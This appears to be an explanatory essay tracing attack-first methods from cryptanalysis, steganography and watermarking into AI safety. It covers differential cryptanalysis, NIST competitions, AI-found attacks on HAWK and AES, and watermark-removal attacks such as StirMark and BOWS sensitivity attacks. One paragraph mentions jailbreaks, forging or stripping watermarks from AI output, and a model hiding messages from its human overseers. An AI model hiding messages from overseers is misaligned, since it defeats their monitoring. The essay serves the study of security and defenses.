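# How Attack-First Methods from Cryptanalysis, Steganography and Watermarking Entered AI Safety Research

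## What is attack-first research?

Attack-first research is a way of judging security mainly by making serious, informed attempts to break defenses. Its practitioners also train newcomers by having them break defenses before building any. The practice has its longest history in cryptography, the design of ciphers and related schemes for protecting information. Researchers also work this way in steganography, which hides the existence of a message, and watermarking, which embeds a signal in a picture, recording or text so that someone can later establish where it came from. People from all three fields have since brought this approach to artificial intelligence (AI) safety research.

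### Ciphers, hidden messages and watermarks

A cipher uses a key, a short secret that sender and receiver share, to turn a readable message into an unreadable one. Cryptanalysis is the study of breaking ciphers, digital signatures and other cryptographic schemes. In the simplest case, the attacker is an eavesdropper who has intercepted the unreadable text and wants to recover the original message or, ideally, the key.

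Academic cryptanalysts use the word "break" broadly. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Bruce Schneier (1999) counts any weakness that lets an attacker do better than trying every key. If trying every key takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack that needs 2^110 is a break, even though nobody could carry it out. Breaks of a deliberately weakened version of a cipher also count, because most attacks on a full cipher begin as attacks on a weakened one, sometimes years earlier. This broad definition gives cryptanalysts early warning of more serious attacks.

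Steganography starts from a different worry. A soldier who exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government is in trouble even if nobody can read them. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, introduced what became the field's standard example, the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners, called Alice and Bob in the literature, want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden. If he finds anything that looks enciphered, he will put both in solitary confinement, so they use a shared secret key to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that Simmons used this story to conceal an application that was still classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for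 example, the number of missiles but not their location, and Simmons needed academics to study how such a device might leak forbidden data.

The warden's task is steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages. He succeeds as soon as he can tell that a letter contains one, even if he can't read it. He may be passive and only inspect the letters, or active and alter them. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the case of a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

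A watermark can work even if everyone knows it is there, as with a copyright mark on a film. An attacker who wants to use the film anyway succeeds by making the mark useless, for instance by removing it or by adding so many other marks that a court cannot tell which one is genuine. A watermark therefore has to survive tampering, while a hidden message has to escape notice, and a technique that is good at one may be poor at the other.

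### What the attacker knows

Any claim that a system is secure depends on what the attacker has to work with. The oldest rule about this comes from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883). The second, which still applies, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The modern wording in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

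Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents can change the key at will, helps to explain the second. Picking a new key after one is lost is easier for an army than replacing every machine after a secret design is lost. Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the 1949 paper that gave cryptography its mathematical basis. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic because the enemy will find out the system eventually. Designers following the principle plan as though the enemy had a copy of the design, but they don't have to publish it.

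A threat model states what the attacker wants, what he can do and what he knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses of machine-learning models, brought this practice to AI. If a program sorts software into harmless and malicious, for example, the attacker's goal might be to get a malicious file classified as harmless. He may change the file in any way that keeps it working, and he knows exactly how the program operates. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can tamper with the model itself. The threat model also limits what attackers can claim. Defeating a defense with larger changes than it is claimed to withstand may be worth publishing, but it does not count as breaking the defense.

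Shannon described what follows as a game with two moves. The designer chooses a system. The cryptanalyst learns of the choice and then picks a method of attack. If W(S, A) is the average work that method A needs to break system S, the cryptanalyst picks the A that makes W smallest, and the designer should look for the S for which this smallest value is as large as possible:

max over S of [ min over A of W(S, A) ]

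An adaptive attack is one that someone devises after the defense is fixed, knowing how the defense works. When researchers test a new defense only against older attacks, it is no surprise that the attacks fail, because the designer knew them and built the defense to stop them. Shannon thought that many ciphers had resisted every known method and then fallen to new ones that analysts invented to break them. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation without a real attempt at adaptive attack "fundamentally flawed".

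### Why a designer's own attacks are weak evidence

Designers do try to break their own work. But Schneier (1998), in a *Crypto-Gram* memo to amateur cipher designers, wrote that anyone, from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that he himself cannot break. The hard part, he wrote, is creating one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis. His later post, *Schneier's Law*, quotes Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone with a little knowledge of deciphering firmly believes he can construct an unbreakable cipher. Schneier's own point is that people offer their failure to break their own cipher as proof of its strength.

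A child's cipher is enough to see what is wrong with that. Replace each letter of the alphabet by another, so that every E becomes, say, a Q and every T an M. The key is the full list of replacements, and there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible lists, about 4 × 10^26. A designer who tests the cipher by trying keys will get nowhere. Shannon imagined a machine that tries a million keys a second; it would need about six trillion years to get halfway through the list. (He printed three trillion, having taken too low a figure for the number of keys.)

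But analysts attack this cipher by counting letters, not by trying keys. E is the most common letter in English, so Q will probably be the most common in the scrambled text. Shannon calculated that in a message of 200 letters, sorting the letters into four groups by frequency, from very common to rare, cuts the possible keys to about 2 × 10^14. The imaginary machine would now need around three years to try half of them. The analyst doesn't need the machine, because he can test a guess about one letter without knowing the others. He checks which letters it stands next to and how often it doubles. Each good guess eliminates a huge number of keys. With about 50 letters of text, usually only one sensible reading remains.

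The designer's calculation was correct, but it measured the cipher's strength only against the one attack he had thought of. His failure to break his own cipher is weak evidence that it is strong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 amateur ciphers are strong, and that the designers' own attacks expose a tenth of the 990 weak ones. Then 891 weak ciphers and 10 strong ones survive, so the chance that a surviving cipher is strong rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. If an expert who can break 95 percent of the weak ones attacks the original 1,000 instead, about 50 weak ciphers survive alongside the 10 strong ones, and a survivor's chance of being strong is roughly one in six. An expert's failure is much better evidence than a beginner's, but it is still not enough to be confident that the cipher is strong.

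This is why cryptographers ask which ciphers a designer has broken before they look at his own. Schneier advised beginners to break published ciphers before designing any, starting with those that had known solutions and then moving on to new ones. He applied the rule to Twofish, a cipher he and his colleagues had entered in a US government competition. He wrote that anyone could have designed something like it, and that its strength came from more than 1,000 hours of analysis by people who had already broken many other ciphers.

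### Three grounds for trust

Attack-first research gives people a reason to trust a scheme, which is its **survival of expert attack**. The strength of that reason depends on who attacked and for how long. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no training who insisted on having his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke the second version in two days and later a third. The fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis in the contract, and the client left happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than before, because the cipher's flaws were no longer obvious and he had a report to show buyers. The same cycle of breaking and repairing worked far better for IPsec, an internet security protocol, because it was public and many people had reason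 to join in.

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can show that an arbitrary system is secure. He concludes that an attack can refute the claim that a protective measure is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that it is necessary. Attacks therefore eliminate defenses that fail, but not those that were never needed. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful about attacks, and argues by analogy with science and mathematics that security claims improve as counterexamples force people to revise them.

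In a **proof from a stated assumption**, the designer shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* explains what such a proof does and does not guarantee. The proof has the form "an attacker who breaks the system in time T can solve the problem in time f(T)". If the problem takes at least 2^80 steps and f(T) is about equal to T, breaking the system takes at least about 2^80 steps. If f(T) is T², the proof guarantees only 2^40 steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Nobody has proved that the underlying problem is hard. Shannon did prove that a cipher can be perfectly secret without any such assumption, but it needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, which is seldom practical. The proof also covers only the kind of attacker the designer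 had in mind, which may not include someone who measures radiation from the decrypting equipment.

Some cryptographers object that pursuing proofs leads to contrived designs, with parts that serve only to make the proof work. Damgård answers that such a part may stop an attack nobody has thought of. His example is an early standard for encryption with RSA, a widely used public-key system. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the standard without solving the hard problem behind RSA, by exploiting the error messages that a receiver sent back. Even a loose proof would have ruled out this attack.

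**Passing fixed tests** is the weakest of these grounds. Ciphers need random numbers for their keys, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random number generators. Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* showed that insecure generators pass them, including sample generators from NIST's own document. One of NIST's samples computes each new bit from only two earlier bits, the previous one and the one 127 places back. Its output looks random, but anyone who has seen 127 bits in a row can calculate all the rest. The tests measure whether numbers look irregular, which is weak evidence that an opponent can't predict them. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and to reject using the suite to assess cryptographic generators.

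### Where these methods reached AI

A modern AI model learns its rules during training instead of having engineers write them. The rules are stored as a vast number of numerical weights, and nobody can yet tell from the weights what the model will do with every input. Ordinary testing finds common failures but misses rare ones. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure. Someone trying to cause the failure may find it much sooner.

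Attack-first methods appeared first in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. For an image x, researchers usually count an altered image x′ as a valid attack if the model misclassifies it and the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number ε. This distance might be the largest change to any pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Chatbots have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, in which they authorize people to attack a system and find its failures before others do.

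Alignment, the effort to get models to pursue the aims their developers intend, is a less obvious field for a cryptanalyst because there may be no outside attacker. Some alignment researchers have still adopted the security mindset, the habit of asking first how a system can be made to fail. Tracing AI output is more familiar work for a cryptanalyst, since developers watermark the text and images their models generate, and attackers try to remove the watermark or forge it on something a person made. The prisoners' problem also applies if a model can hide messages in innocent-looking text, with the model as the prisoner and its human overseers as the warden.

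Whether all this has helped depends partly on the quality of defenses, meaning whether those built after a wave of attacks hold up better than those built before it. It also depends on publication norms, the rules and customs about who may publish an attack and when. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, quote Kerckhoffs's insistence that he was not "acting like a bad citizen" in exposing weak ciphers, since officers who had never learned to break a cipher would keep making the blunders that gave theirs away. But attackers can also learn from a published attack, so the offense-defense balance matters too. This is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing an attack, and it depends largely on whether defenders can repair a flaw before attackers use it.

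## Did open codebreaking make ciphers stronger?

Kerckhoffs thought that codebreaking leads to better designs. The best evidence on whether he was right comes from block ciphers, which encrypt a message in fixed-size blocks, because cryptanalysts have attacked them publicly since the late 1970s. Their first major target was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. DES uses a 56-bit key to encrypt 64 bits at a time. It puts each block through 16 rounds of the same scrambling operation and mixes in some of the key at every round.

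For 15 years, nobody published an attack on full DES that was faster than searching through the keys, which takes about 2^55 trials. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) then presented one.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

The attacker chooses messages and sees how the target encrypts them under a key he doesn't know. He picks the messages in pairs, so that the two in each pair differ in exactly the bits he wants, and then follows the difference instead of the messages. The difference between two strings of bits, written X ⊕ X*, has a 1 wherever they disagree and a 0 wherever they agree. Its great advantage is that the key drops out. When the cipher combines both strings with the same key bits K, the difference stays as it was:

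(X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X* ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X*

The only parts of DES that change a difference unpredictably are its eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each replace six bits with four. Even these are somewhat predictable. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) examines the 64 ordered pairs of inputs to the first S-box that differ by 110100. The output difference 0010 occurs 16 times, and eight of the 16 possible output differences never occur. If all were equally common, each would occur four times.

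An attacker can use this unevenness to find key bits. Suppose the attacker knows the two values just before the key is mixed in, 000001 and 110101, and knows that the output difference is 1101. According to the book's table, only eight inputs to the S-box fit, so only eight of the 64 possible values for those six key bits remain. A second pair, 100001 and 010101 with output difference 0011, leaves six values, only two of which are also among the first eight. The attacker can usually tell which of the two is correct by using a pair with a different input difference.

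With 16 rounds, the attacker sees only the input and output. He therefore looks for a chain of differences in which each is likely to lead to the next. The probability p of the whole chain is roughly the product of the probabilities of its steps. A pair that follows the whole chain leads him to the key, while other pairs lead to wrong keys, which he can discard by trying them. On average, one in every 1/p pairs follows the chain, so he needs about that many.

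Biham and Shamir attacked DES with a two-round pattern that repeats with a probability of about 1/234. Six repetitions have a probability of (1/234)^6, or 2^-47.2. A seventh would have lowered this to 2^-55.1 and made the attack slower than trying every key, but they found a way to group the messages that covered one more round without lowering the probability. The attack needs about 2^47, or 140 trillion, chosen messages.

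### A secret method and a weak cipher

This was a break by the academic definition, but it put few users in danger. Coppersmith (1994) points out in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the attacker must get the target's own machine to encrypt more than 10^15 bytes of his choosing, whereas he can search for the key on his own computers. The short key turned out to be the real weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

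Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES, revealed that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had chosen the S-boxes to defeat it. One of the team's rules was that no input difference could produce the same output difference more than a quarter of the time, which is how often 0010 occurs in the example above. Other rules forced any chain of differences to pass through many S-boxes, so that its probability would shrink quickly.

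IBM didn't publish these rules. After discussing them, IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, decided that publication would reveal a method that worked against many ciphers and give up an American advantage over other countries. The NSA was also pressing academic cryptographers over what they published. IBM's silence led many people to suspect that DES contained a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir found the opposite when they altered the cipher. DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break, and merely reordering the eight existing ones could reduce the attack to about 2^38 chosen messages.

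DES is therefore good evidence for designing with attacks in mind, but not for doing so openly. What the secrecy cost shows up in the ciphers that other people designed without knowing the method. The Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL in 1987 as a faster alternative to DES, and it became Japan's first commercially successful cipher. The original had four rounds. Within a year Bert den Boer had broken it with between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages. NTT doubled the number of rounds to eight, and Biham and Shamir broke that version with about 128. NTT then let users choose the number of rounds, and the same two men showed that any version with up to 31 rounds would fall faster than by a search for the key. Their method also worked against several other designs of the period, including the hash functions Snefru and N-Hash. (A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short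 fingerprint.)

FEAL contributed more to cryptography as a target for attacks than as a cipher. Coppersmith notes that den Boer's attack already contained some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis, and Biham and Shamir wrote that FEAL "motivated the first version of our attack". FEAL also led Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric to linear cryptanalysis, as he recalled in a talk, *Celebrating the 25th year of FEAL* (Matsui, 2012). This general method looks for combinations of message bits, encrypted bits and key bits that add up to an even number slightly more or less than half the time. The attacker has to know some messages but doesn't have to choose them. By 1992 Matsui and a colleague could break four-round FEAL with five known messages. In 1994 he used the method to recover a DES key in the first such experiment reported publicly. FEAL was still a useful target twenty years later,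 when Carmeli and Biham (2014) described in *Linear Cryptanalysis of FEAL 8X* how they had won a prize Matsui had offered for breaking it with as little data as possible.

Once both methods were public, any designer could calculate how well a new cipher would resist them. The Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen did this for Rijndael, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. They proved that any single chain of differences through four of its rounds has a probability of at most 2^-150. An attacker relying on such a chain would need more pairs than exist, because a 128-bit block has only 2^128 possible values. The shortest version of AES has ten rounds, and the best-known attack on all ten, from 2011, takes about 2^126 operations, which is less than four times faster than trying all 2^128 keys. Rijndael is the strongest evidence that open codebreaking led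 to better ciphers, because its designers turned published attacks into a design rule.

### Competitions as filters

AES won the first of several public competitions run by NIST. Teams submit designs, anyone may attack them, and NIST drops candidates in rounds. NIST held the second competition, for a hash function called SHA-3, after the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found serious attacks on the hash functions then in use. The later competitions are for post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

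| Competition | First round | Second round | Third round | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (1998–2000) | 15 | 5 | none | Rijndael |
| SHA-3 (2008–2012) | 51 | 14 | 5 | Keccak |
| Post-quantum (2017–2025) | 69 | 26 | 15 | four in 2022, a fifth in 2025 |
| Additional post-quantum signatures (2023– ) | 40 | 14 | 9 | none yet |

The AES competition used attacks to remove weak ciphers and then chose among the strong ones largely on other grounds. NIST cut the field from 15 to five using public analyses and comments on speed and cost as well as security, and some of the candidates it dropped had not been broken. Nobody had broken any of the five finalists, which included Schneier's Twofish. NIST thought that Serpent, another finalist, had a high margin of security and that Rijndael had an adequate one, but it chose Rijndael, which was much faster.

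The post-quantum competition was a harder test, because many of its candidates relied on mathematical problems that few people had studied. Researchers broke two of them very late in the competition. One was Rainbow, a signature scheme, which is a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers had published it in 2005, and by 2022 it was one of NIST's three signature finalists. In February of that year, Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, showed that he could recover a secret key for its smallest proposed version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

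SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, was based on an idea from 2011 and entered the competition in 2017. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Rainbow had survived for 17 years and the idea behind SIKE for 11. The public process caught both before they became standards, but it nearly missed Rainbow.

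### Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES

NIST (2026) announced that nine candidates, including HAWK, were left in the competition for additional signatures by May 2026. Like several other post-quantum schemes, HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Its designers start with a highly structured lattice and disguise it. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to recognize that the disguised lattice is the original seen from a different angle. NIST liked HAWK's speed and small signatures but asked for more analysis of this problem, which was fairly new. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) quotes this request and observes that HAWK's security proofs had become more rigorous over the years while the problem they rely on had become "less clean".

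On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that earlier researchers had proved an attack would be possible if a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice could be found efficiently, but hadn't settled whether an attacker could do this for HAWK. Claude found such a symmetry and used it to roughly halve the effective length of the key. For HAWK-256, a small version, this cut the expected work of recovering the key from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Finding and checking the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the person supervising was not an expert on lattices.

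The HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but made it too inefficient to compete. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a colleague who had worked on one of them says that only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, so Claude may have brought the discovery forward by only a few days, but it finished a line of attack that specialists had left unfinished through two rounds of review.

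In the second result, Claude improved the best known attack on a version of AES shortened from ten rounds to seven. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values. Claude found a way of comparing data that gives the same answer for all 256, and this, with some further savings, made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The work took Claude about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that the attack was correct.

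Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considered the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard and because anyone can check the attack by running it on the small version. He was struck that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, just a more thorough use of existing tools. He found the AES result much less interesting. It modestly improves on work from 2013, but still takes 2^89 operations and requires the target to first encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. Since nobody can run such an attack, Green wasn't sure how much of the speedup was real.

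AI also helped to show that a proposed attack didn't work. In June 2026 four researchers conjectured in a paper that HAWK could be broken in polynomial time, meaning that longer keys would have added little protection. Saarinen used AI models to build a working version of their attack in about two days. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice that size. He traced the failure to one of the paper's unproved assumptions. At the end of July Cong Ling, one of the four, wrote to NIST's public forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis."

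### How much credit the attacks deserve

The survival of AES is weak evidence on its own that designers had improved, because with 15 ciphers in the competition, one was likely to come through even if designers had learned nothing since FEAL. Cryptanalysts found serious flaws in several of the others, including LOKI97, FROG and Magenta, and they attacked Magenta at the same conference where its designers presented it. Comparing whole generations of ciphers is a fairer test. Biham and Shamir's single method weakened most of the public designs of the late 1980s that they tried it on, but ten years later it threatened none of the five AES finalists. Some of that improvement has other causes, since faster computers made extra rounds practical and NIST required keys of at least 128 bits. But more rounds alone hadn't made FEAL secure, and designers needed the published attacks to work out how many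 rounds were enough.

The lesson carried over poorly to post-quantum schemes. Green argues that this is because a block cipher can be as messy as its designer likes, whereas a public-key scheme needs a tidy mathematical structure with a secret shortcut through it. People have found only a handful of such structures, and too few experts have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. The number of years a scheme has been under review is therefore a poor measure of how closely it has been studied. For example, 60 hours of concentrated machine work on HAWK turned up a weakness that reviewers had missed during two years of official review.

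Proofs of security deserve some of the credit too, though cryptographers disagree about how much. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, that proofs often mislead people about how safe a scheme is. One of their examples was OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Its designers published a proof in 1994, and Victor Shoup found a gap in it seven years later. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in a 2006 essay that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography is for. The OAEP example also counts against them, because soon after Shoup found the gap, other researchers proved that the scheme is secure when used with RSA, under a standard assumption. The scheme survived, and its users learned exactly what its security depends on.

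Such proofs still assume that the underlying problem is hard, and that assumption failed for SIKE and HAWK. Cryptographers have little evidence that a problem is hard except that people have tried to solve it and failed. Even Daemen and Rijmen's proof for Rijndael covers only the kinds of attack that cryptanalysts had already discovered.

The post-quantum schemes that did become standards also rely on such a problem. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for some of the structured lattice problems behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As the problems grow, the algorithm is faster than any earlier method, but it doesn't threaten the standards at the sizes people use. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a group of 21 independent cryptographers calculated that even 2^1000 quantum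 operations would fall far short of what the attack needs. They expect others to improve it, and Anthropic now has less confidence that structured lattices will hold up in the long run. Three companion papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that both companies have also found weaknesses in internet cryptography that they haven't published, but that these don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The 21 cryptographers advise organizations to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort.

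## What did public attacks do to image and audio watermarking and to steganography?

In the late 1990s, Ross Anderson and two colleagues at Cambridge decided to attack every copyright mark they could find. *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998) predicted that watermarking and steganography would develop as cryptography had, with attacks leading to stronger systems. Researchers in both fields then attacked each other's work in public for two decades, often in organized contests. Steganographers learned to hide messages much better and worked out how much they could safely hide. Watermarking researchers also built better marks, but people don't trust any of them against a determined attacker the way they trust the cipher AES.

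### How a spread-spectrum watermark works

Many watermarks of the 1990s used spread spectrum, an idea from military radio. Cox, Doërr and Furon explain in *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (2006) that a spread-spectrum transmitter spreads each bit of a message thinly over many frequencies, in a pattern that only the sender and receiver know. An enemy listening to one frequency hears almost nothing, and jamming all of them would take too much power.

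The owner of a recording can do something similar. A secret key generates a long sequence of values w, each either +1 or −1, and the owner adds a small multiple of it to the sound. If x is an original sample and a is the strength of the mark, the marked sample is

y = x + a·w

To look for the mark in a suspect copy, the owner multiplies each sample by its value of w and adds up the results. The mark contributes +a every time, because w × w is always 1, so over N samples it adds aN. The music contributes positive and negative amounts about equally often. These mostly cancel, leaving a total of around σ√N, where σ is the typical size of a sample. The detector's score compares the two totals:

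z = aN / (σ√N) = a√N/σ

If the mark has strength a = 1, the music has typical size σ = 20 and there are N = 10,000 samples, the score is 1 × 100/20 = 5. An unmarked recording would score that high by chance only about once in 3.5 million tries. The mark is 20 times weaker than the music, but the detector can find it because the evidence adds up over many samples.

This works only if every sample is multiplied by its own value of w. If a pirate cuts off the first sample, each remaining sample is multiplied by its neighbor's value instead. The products are then negative as often as positive, so the mark typically adds about 100 to the total instead of 10,000, and its contribution to z falls from 5 to about 0.05. A detector can recover from a single cut by trying different starting points, but not from many small cuts and repetitions, because no single starting point then lines up all the samples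 with their values.

Petitcolas and colleagues made such changes to audio by dividing a recording into stretches of 500 samples and deleting or repeating one sample at random in each. Listeners could hardly hear the difference, even in classical music. In the example above, only about a sixth of the samples would still line up on average, and z would fall below 1.

### StirMark and the first generation of marks

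The Cambridge group's program StirMark did the same to pictures. It stretched, sheared, shifted and rotated an image by amounts too small to notice, and added slight errors like those from printing and scanning. Many marks could survive any one of these changes but not a combination.

One of the best-known marks came from the electronics company NEC. Its designers, Cox, Kilian and colleagues, argued in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* (1996) that a mark should sit in the parts of a picture that matter most to the eye, where an attacker can't remove it without spoiling the picture. But this didn't keep the mark aligned with the detector. On a photograph of King's College Chapel, StirMark cut the detector's score from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detection threshold. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that recognizing a mark after an attack was harder than inserting it.

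StirMark defeated most of the commercial schemes of the time. The main exception was echo hiding, which encodes bits as echoes too short to hear. The group broke it with a separate attack that estimated each echo and subtracted it. Some systems had simpler problems. One company's software searched the web for marked pictures, but it could miss a picture that someone had cut into tiles, which a browser would still display as the original image. Another popular program, which came with Adobe Photoshop, protected each user's identity with only a two-digit password.

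Designers responded to the attacks. In *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, Petitcolas and Anderson (1999) turned these attacks into a benchmark, a common set of tests that any mark should survive. In *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, Kirovski and Malvar (2003) presented ways to keep an audio detector aligned and to make the mark harder to estimate and remove.

In *Why Watermarking is Nonsense*, Herley called the new robustness an "illusion of progress". He argued that most marks protect only versions close to the marked original, whereas an attacker can use any version that is still valuable. A slightly bent photograph looks the same to a person but differs from the original at nearly every pixel. Benchmarks cover only the variations someone has already thought of.

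### The BOWS contests

The Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contests went further by letting people invent their own attacks. Piva and Barni (2007), in *The first BOWS Contest (Break Our Watermarking System)*, wrote that the aim was to learn which attacks people would come up with, not to prove that a watermark was good. From December 2005 to March 2006, contestants had three watermarked images and an online detector, but no description of the watermark. They had to remove it while keeping image quality above 30 decibels (higher means less damage), which allows a typical change of about 8 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The team with the best average quality won.

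The winners came from Binghamton University. *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes how they worked out the watermark's secret design before seriously trying to remove the mark. Access to the detector was enough to do this. They gave it heavily distorted images that set off false alarms, and learned from its output which frequencies it examined. They also found that noise spikes could mislead it.

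Piva and Barni's *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest* reports that the most successful approach was a sensitivity attack. The attacker starts with an image that the detector only just recognizes as watermarked, makes small changes, and checks after each one whether the detector still finds the mark. Each result reveals a little about which changes affect detection, and with enough results the attacker can find a small change that removes the mark. Freedom to Tinker (2006), a Princeton technology blog, describes its contributors using detectors this way against other systems, including those in the music industry's SDMI challenge.

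For the second contest, which ran from July 2007 to April 2008, Furon and Bas designed the mark *Broken Arrows*. They varied the mark more from image to image and randomized the shape of the region in which the detector reports a mark, so that attackers would learn less from each detector response. The organizers at first allowed 30 detector queries a day from each internet address, then lifted the limit so that contestants could try sensitivity attacks, as *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) recounts. They later released 10,000 images marked with the same key. Bas and Andreas Westfeld used these to estimate the key, and could then remove the mark with very little damage to the images.

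Broken Arrows has compared well with newer watermarks. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) tested it against Videoseal and TrustMark, which use neural networks to embed and detect marks. They set all three to the same visual strength and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. An attacker with full knowledge of the neural detectors could erase their marks with changes of about a quarter of a brightness level. Erasing Broken Arrows took changes about ten times larger, even though the attacker had its key. Overall, the neural marks survived ordinary processing no better than Broken Arrows, although Videoseal was slightly ahead.

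The comparison is limited because it left out cropping, rotation and other geometric changes, which defeated the marks of the 1990s but which modern marks are built to handle. Videoseal also did better against one type of attack when the attacker could accept a visibly worse picture. But the neural marks' detectors use no secret key, so anyone who obtains a detector can erase the mark or copy it onto another image. Researchers in the older field knew how to avoid this basic weakness.

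### Why watermarking is not cryptography

A secret key protects a watermark much less than it protects a cipher, as Cox and colleagues show by comparing how hard each key is to guess. Someone who has all but one bit of a good cipher's key right still gets nonsense, but an attacker with an approximate copy of a spread-spectrum mark's secret sequence can subtract it from the picture and remove most of the mark. In practice, a sequence that matches the real one at 70 percent of positions is enough.

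For a sequence of n values, this shrinks the search from about 2^n possibilities to about 2^(0.12n). A 256-bit cipher key has 2^256 possible values, but an attacker could find a good enough copy of a 256-value watermark in around 2^31 guesses, or two billion. Guessing is still impractical against long marks, since the 10,000 samples of the earlier example would require about 2^1200 guesses. The greater danger is that marked content leaks information about the sequence, as the 10,000 BOWS images did, and that the attacker can use a partial answer.

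Cryptographers solved the problem of sharing keys by giving each person a public key and a private one. Several watermarking researchers hoped that separate keys for embedding and detection would similarly let anyone read a mark without being able to remove it. Cox and colleagues consider this analogy wrong, because an attacker who has the detection key can still calculate a small change that defeats the detector. In 2006 they knew of no practical scheme that achieved what those researchers had hoped for, and no proof that one was possible.

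They recommend treating a watermark as a way of delivering bits over an unreliable channel, with cryptography as a separate layer on top. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading the message in a mark, and a digital signature can show whether the message is genuine, but neither can stop someone from destroying the mark.

### How steganography and steganalysis improved each other

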